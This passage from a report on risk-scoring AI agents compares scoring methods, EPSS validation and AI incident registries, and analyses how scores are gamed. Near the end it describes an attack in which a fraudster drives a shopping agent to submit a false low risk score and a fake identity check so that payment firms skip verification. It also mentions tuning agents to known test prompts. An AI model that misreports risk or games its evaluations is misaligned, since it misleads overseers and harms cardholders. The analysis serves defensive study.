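The two methods rank the agents in broadly the same order but place the cutoff differently. Four agents are High under TrustX, but only the physical agent is certain to reach the finance threshold, and two of the others can't reach it at all. Decision support and transaction agents have the same range of finance scores because the finance score has no rating for data sensitivity, the one dimension that made decision support High. Both columns use the same assessors' ratings, so separate assessments would probably agree less.

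Scoring systems for ordinary software also disagree with one another. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* compared four systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. Only five flaws appeared in every system's top 100. When the researchers sorted the scores into bins, agreement was no better than chance for any pair of systems. Sorting into bins exaggerates the disagreement, because one system puts nearly all its scores in the lowest bin and could rank flaws exactly as another does yet still seem to disagree. But the correlations between rankings were also mostly weak.

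Even successive versions of one system can score the same flaw differently. *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge* (2026) found that versions 2 and 3 of CVSS differed by an average of 1.52 points across 113 flaws, and by as much as 5.7 points.

### Checking a score against real attacks

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a software flaw within the next 30 days. FIRST, the organisation that maintains CVSS, developed EPSS with academic researchers. *Vulnerability Management Chaining* (2025) explains that EPSS learns from descriptions of flaws, their age and reports of attacks, and produces new scores every day. People can check each prediction once the 30 days have passed.

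Two common measures are efficiency, the share of prioritised flaws that attackers exploit, and coverage, the share of exploited flaws that the team had prioritised. Suppose attackers exploit 50 of 1,000 flaws, and a team fixes the 100 with the highest scores, including 30 of the 50. Its efficiency is 30 per cent and coverage 60 per cent. If it fixed all 1,000, coverage would rise to 100 per cent but efficiency would fall to 5 per cent.

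*Vulnerability Management Chaining* reports that published research found EPSS significantly better than CVSS on both measures. An early version of EPSS predicted exploitation over 12 months instead of 30 days. According to *Predictive Exposure and Cryptographic Readiness* (2026), that version had an AUC of 0.838, which means it would rank an exploited flaw above an unexploited one about 84 per cent of the time.

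*Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* reports much less favourable results. Attackers are known to have exploited 13 of the 600 flaws it covers, and its counts allow a rough comparison.

| | CVSS score of 7 or more | Three highest occupied EPSS bins |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws prioritised | More than 300 | 4 |
| Exploited flaws among them | 12 | 1 |
| Efficiency | Under 4% | 25% |
| Coverage | 92% | 8% |

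CVSS covers almost every exploited flaw because it flags over half of all flaws. EPSS flags fewer and misses nearly all the exploited ones. Neither result is precise, because there are only 13 exploited flaws. The comparison is also a little unfair to CVSS, because FIRST says it measures severity and people shouldn't use it to measure risk.

The study also looked at 1,226 flaws in CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities. Only 19.9 per cent had reached an EPSS score of 0.5 in any monthly score before CISA listed them. The researchers conclude that EPSS performs poorly, but this figure alone doesn't show that. If EPSS gave 1,000 flaws a 3 per cent chance each and attackers exploited 30 of them, the forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, even though all 30 had low scores. To test the forecasts, researchers also have to count the flaws that nobody exploited. Stronger evidence against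 EPSS is that 22 per cent of the exploited flaws had no EPSS score before CISA listed them.

### What would agents need for the same check?

Researchers can test EPSS because flaws have standard identification numbers, CISA lists those that attackers have exploited, and public databases contain thousands of others for comparison. Nobody has equivalent records for agents.

*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) compares what the main AI incident databases record. The AI Incident Database links public reports to incidents and records harms, with optional labels for autonomy and causes. The OECD's monitor groups news stories and records the harm, its severity, who was affected and where. AIAAIC, a hand-curated collection, covers risks, harms, sectors and governance. MIT's tracker relabels records from the AI Incident Database by cause, type of risk and severity. None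 consistently requires the facts that an agent score uses, such as the agent's autonomy and tools.

The researchers built a registry to fill this gap, with 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and September 2026. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 8 per cent of those about assistants involved actual harm, compared with 54 per cent of those about fully autonomous agents, but this difference nearly disappears once the records are separated by how the event became public.

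| Source of the record | Assistants: records with harm | Fully autonomous agents: records with harm |
|---|---|---|
| Security disclosures and research demonstrations | 1 of 76 | 2 of 26 |
| Real attacks, and failures without an attacker | 6 of 7 | 30 of 33 |
| All | 7 of 83 | 32 of 59 |

Researchers reported most of the assistant cases before anyone came to harm, which keeps the assistants' overall rate of harm low. The registry can't show whether autonomy makes harm more likely. It lists tool access as unknown in all 487 records, and its information on reversibility and financial loss is too sparse for an analysis of either. Nobody could work out these agents' TrustX or *Recursive Governance* scores from the records alone.

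*Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) draws on 23 experts to list what a report on an agent security incident should contain. The report should state how much autonomy the agent was designed to have and how much it had during the incident, because the two can differ. For the same reason, it should list both the tools the agent could use and those it did use. Other entries include the identity and permissions behind each tool call, changes to memory, and who started the task. For the refund agent, such a report would show whether a wrongful payment began with a customer's message or a staff mistake.

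The law will require only some of these reports. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, which applies from August 2026, requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents. According to Pustozerova and colleagues, harm triggers this duty, but a security breach alone doesn't. A company that stopped an attack on its agent would therefore not have to report it, although the attempt would be useful evidence. The refund agent almost certainly isn't a high-risk system anyway.

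Even perfect incident reports would need to be combined with a count of agents that had no incident. Suppose the reports show 100 incidents among agents rated High and 50 among those rated Medium. If companies run 10,000 High agents and 1,000 Medium ones, the incident rates are 1 per cent and 5 per cent, so the tiers are the wrong way round. The count should also include how much work each agent does, since an agent that handles 10,000 conversations a month has more chances to fail than one that handles 100. Insurers could supply some of this data, because their records include customers who never made a claim.

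Controls can also make a useful score look wrong. If companies supervise High agents more closely, those agents may have fewer incidents than Medium ones. Researchers would have to record each agent's controls and compare agents that have similar controls. They would also need large groups. If 2 per cent of High agents and 1 per cent of Medium agents had an incident each year, a study would need about 2,300 of each to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

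### When teams want a low score

A team that can't launch its agent until the score is low enough can either make the agent safer or change its answers in the assessment. Changed answers could lower the refund agent's scores without preventing any wrongful refunds. Changing one TrustX rating from 3 to 2 could move the agent from High to Medium, and calling its controls "strong" would lower its AIVSS score from 7.4 to 4.9.

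People adjust ratings even when nobody rewards them for it. One participant in the study by Wunder and colleagues thought a flaw deserved a Low score, and got one by arbitrarily entering that the attacker needed physical access. Another called CVSS a "veneer of objectivity" over the scorer's own opinion.

A score is easier to game when the party being scored supplies the data. Aviv and colleagues built a test system using Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which lets a shopping agent attach risk information to a payment. In their attack, a fraudster with a stolen card runs the agent, enters a low risk score and falsely states that the cardholder has passed an extra identity check. The payment companies then skip the check. The researchers propose accepting risk information only if an authorised source has signed it.

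Rules against gaming can also miss the most likely kind. *Recursive Governance* presents its cap on tool scores as closing a "gaming vector", but a team that wants a low score would merge tools rather than add them, and the cap doesn't prevent that.

Tests are harder to game than questionnaires, but people have gamed them. In 2015, Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. A developer could similarly tune an agent to a known set of test prompts without making it safer in ordinary use.

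Gaming could also corrupt the incident data. If every reported incident raised an agent's score, teams would have a reason to report fewer, and the riskiest agents might appear to have the best records. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest European aviation as a better model because its rules combine mandatory and voluntary reporting, remove identifying details and avoid punishing people who report. A company could also ask someone outside the team to check the ratings. In Wunder and colleagues' study, 55 per cent of participants already had colleagues regularly review CVSS scores, but a colleague working to the same launch date may not be an effective check.
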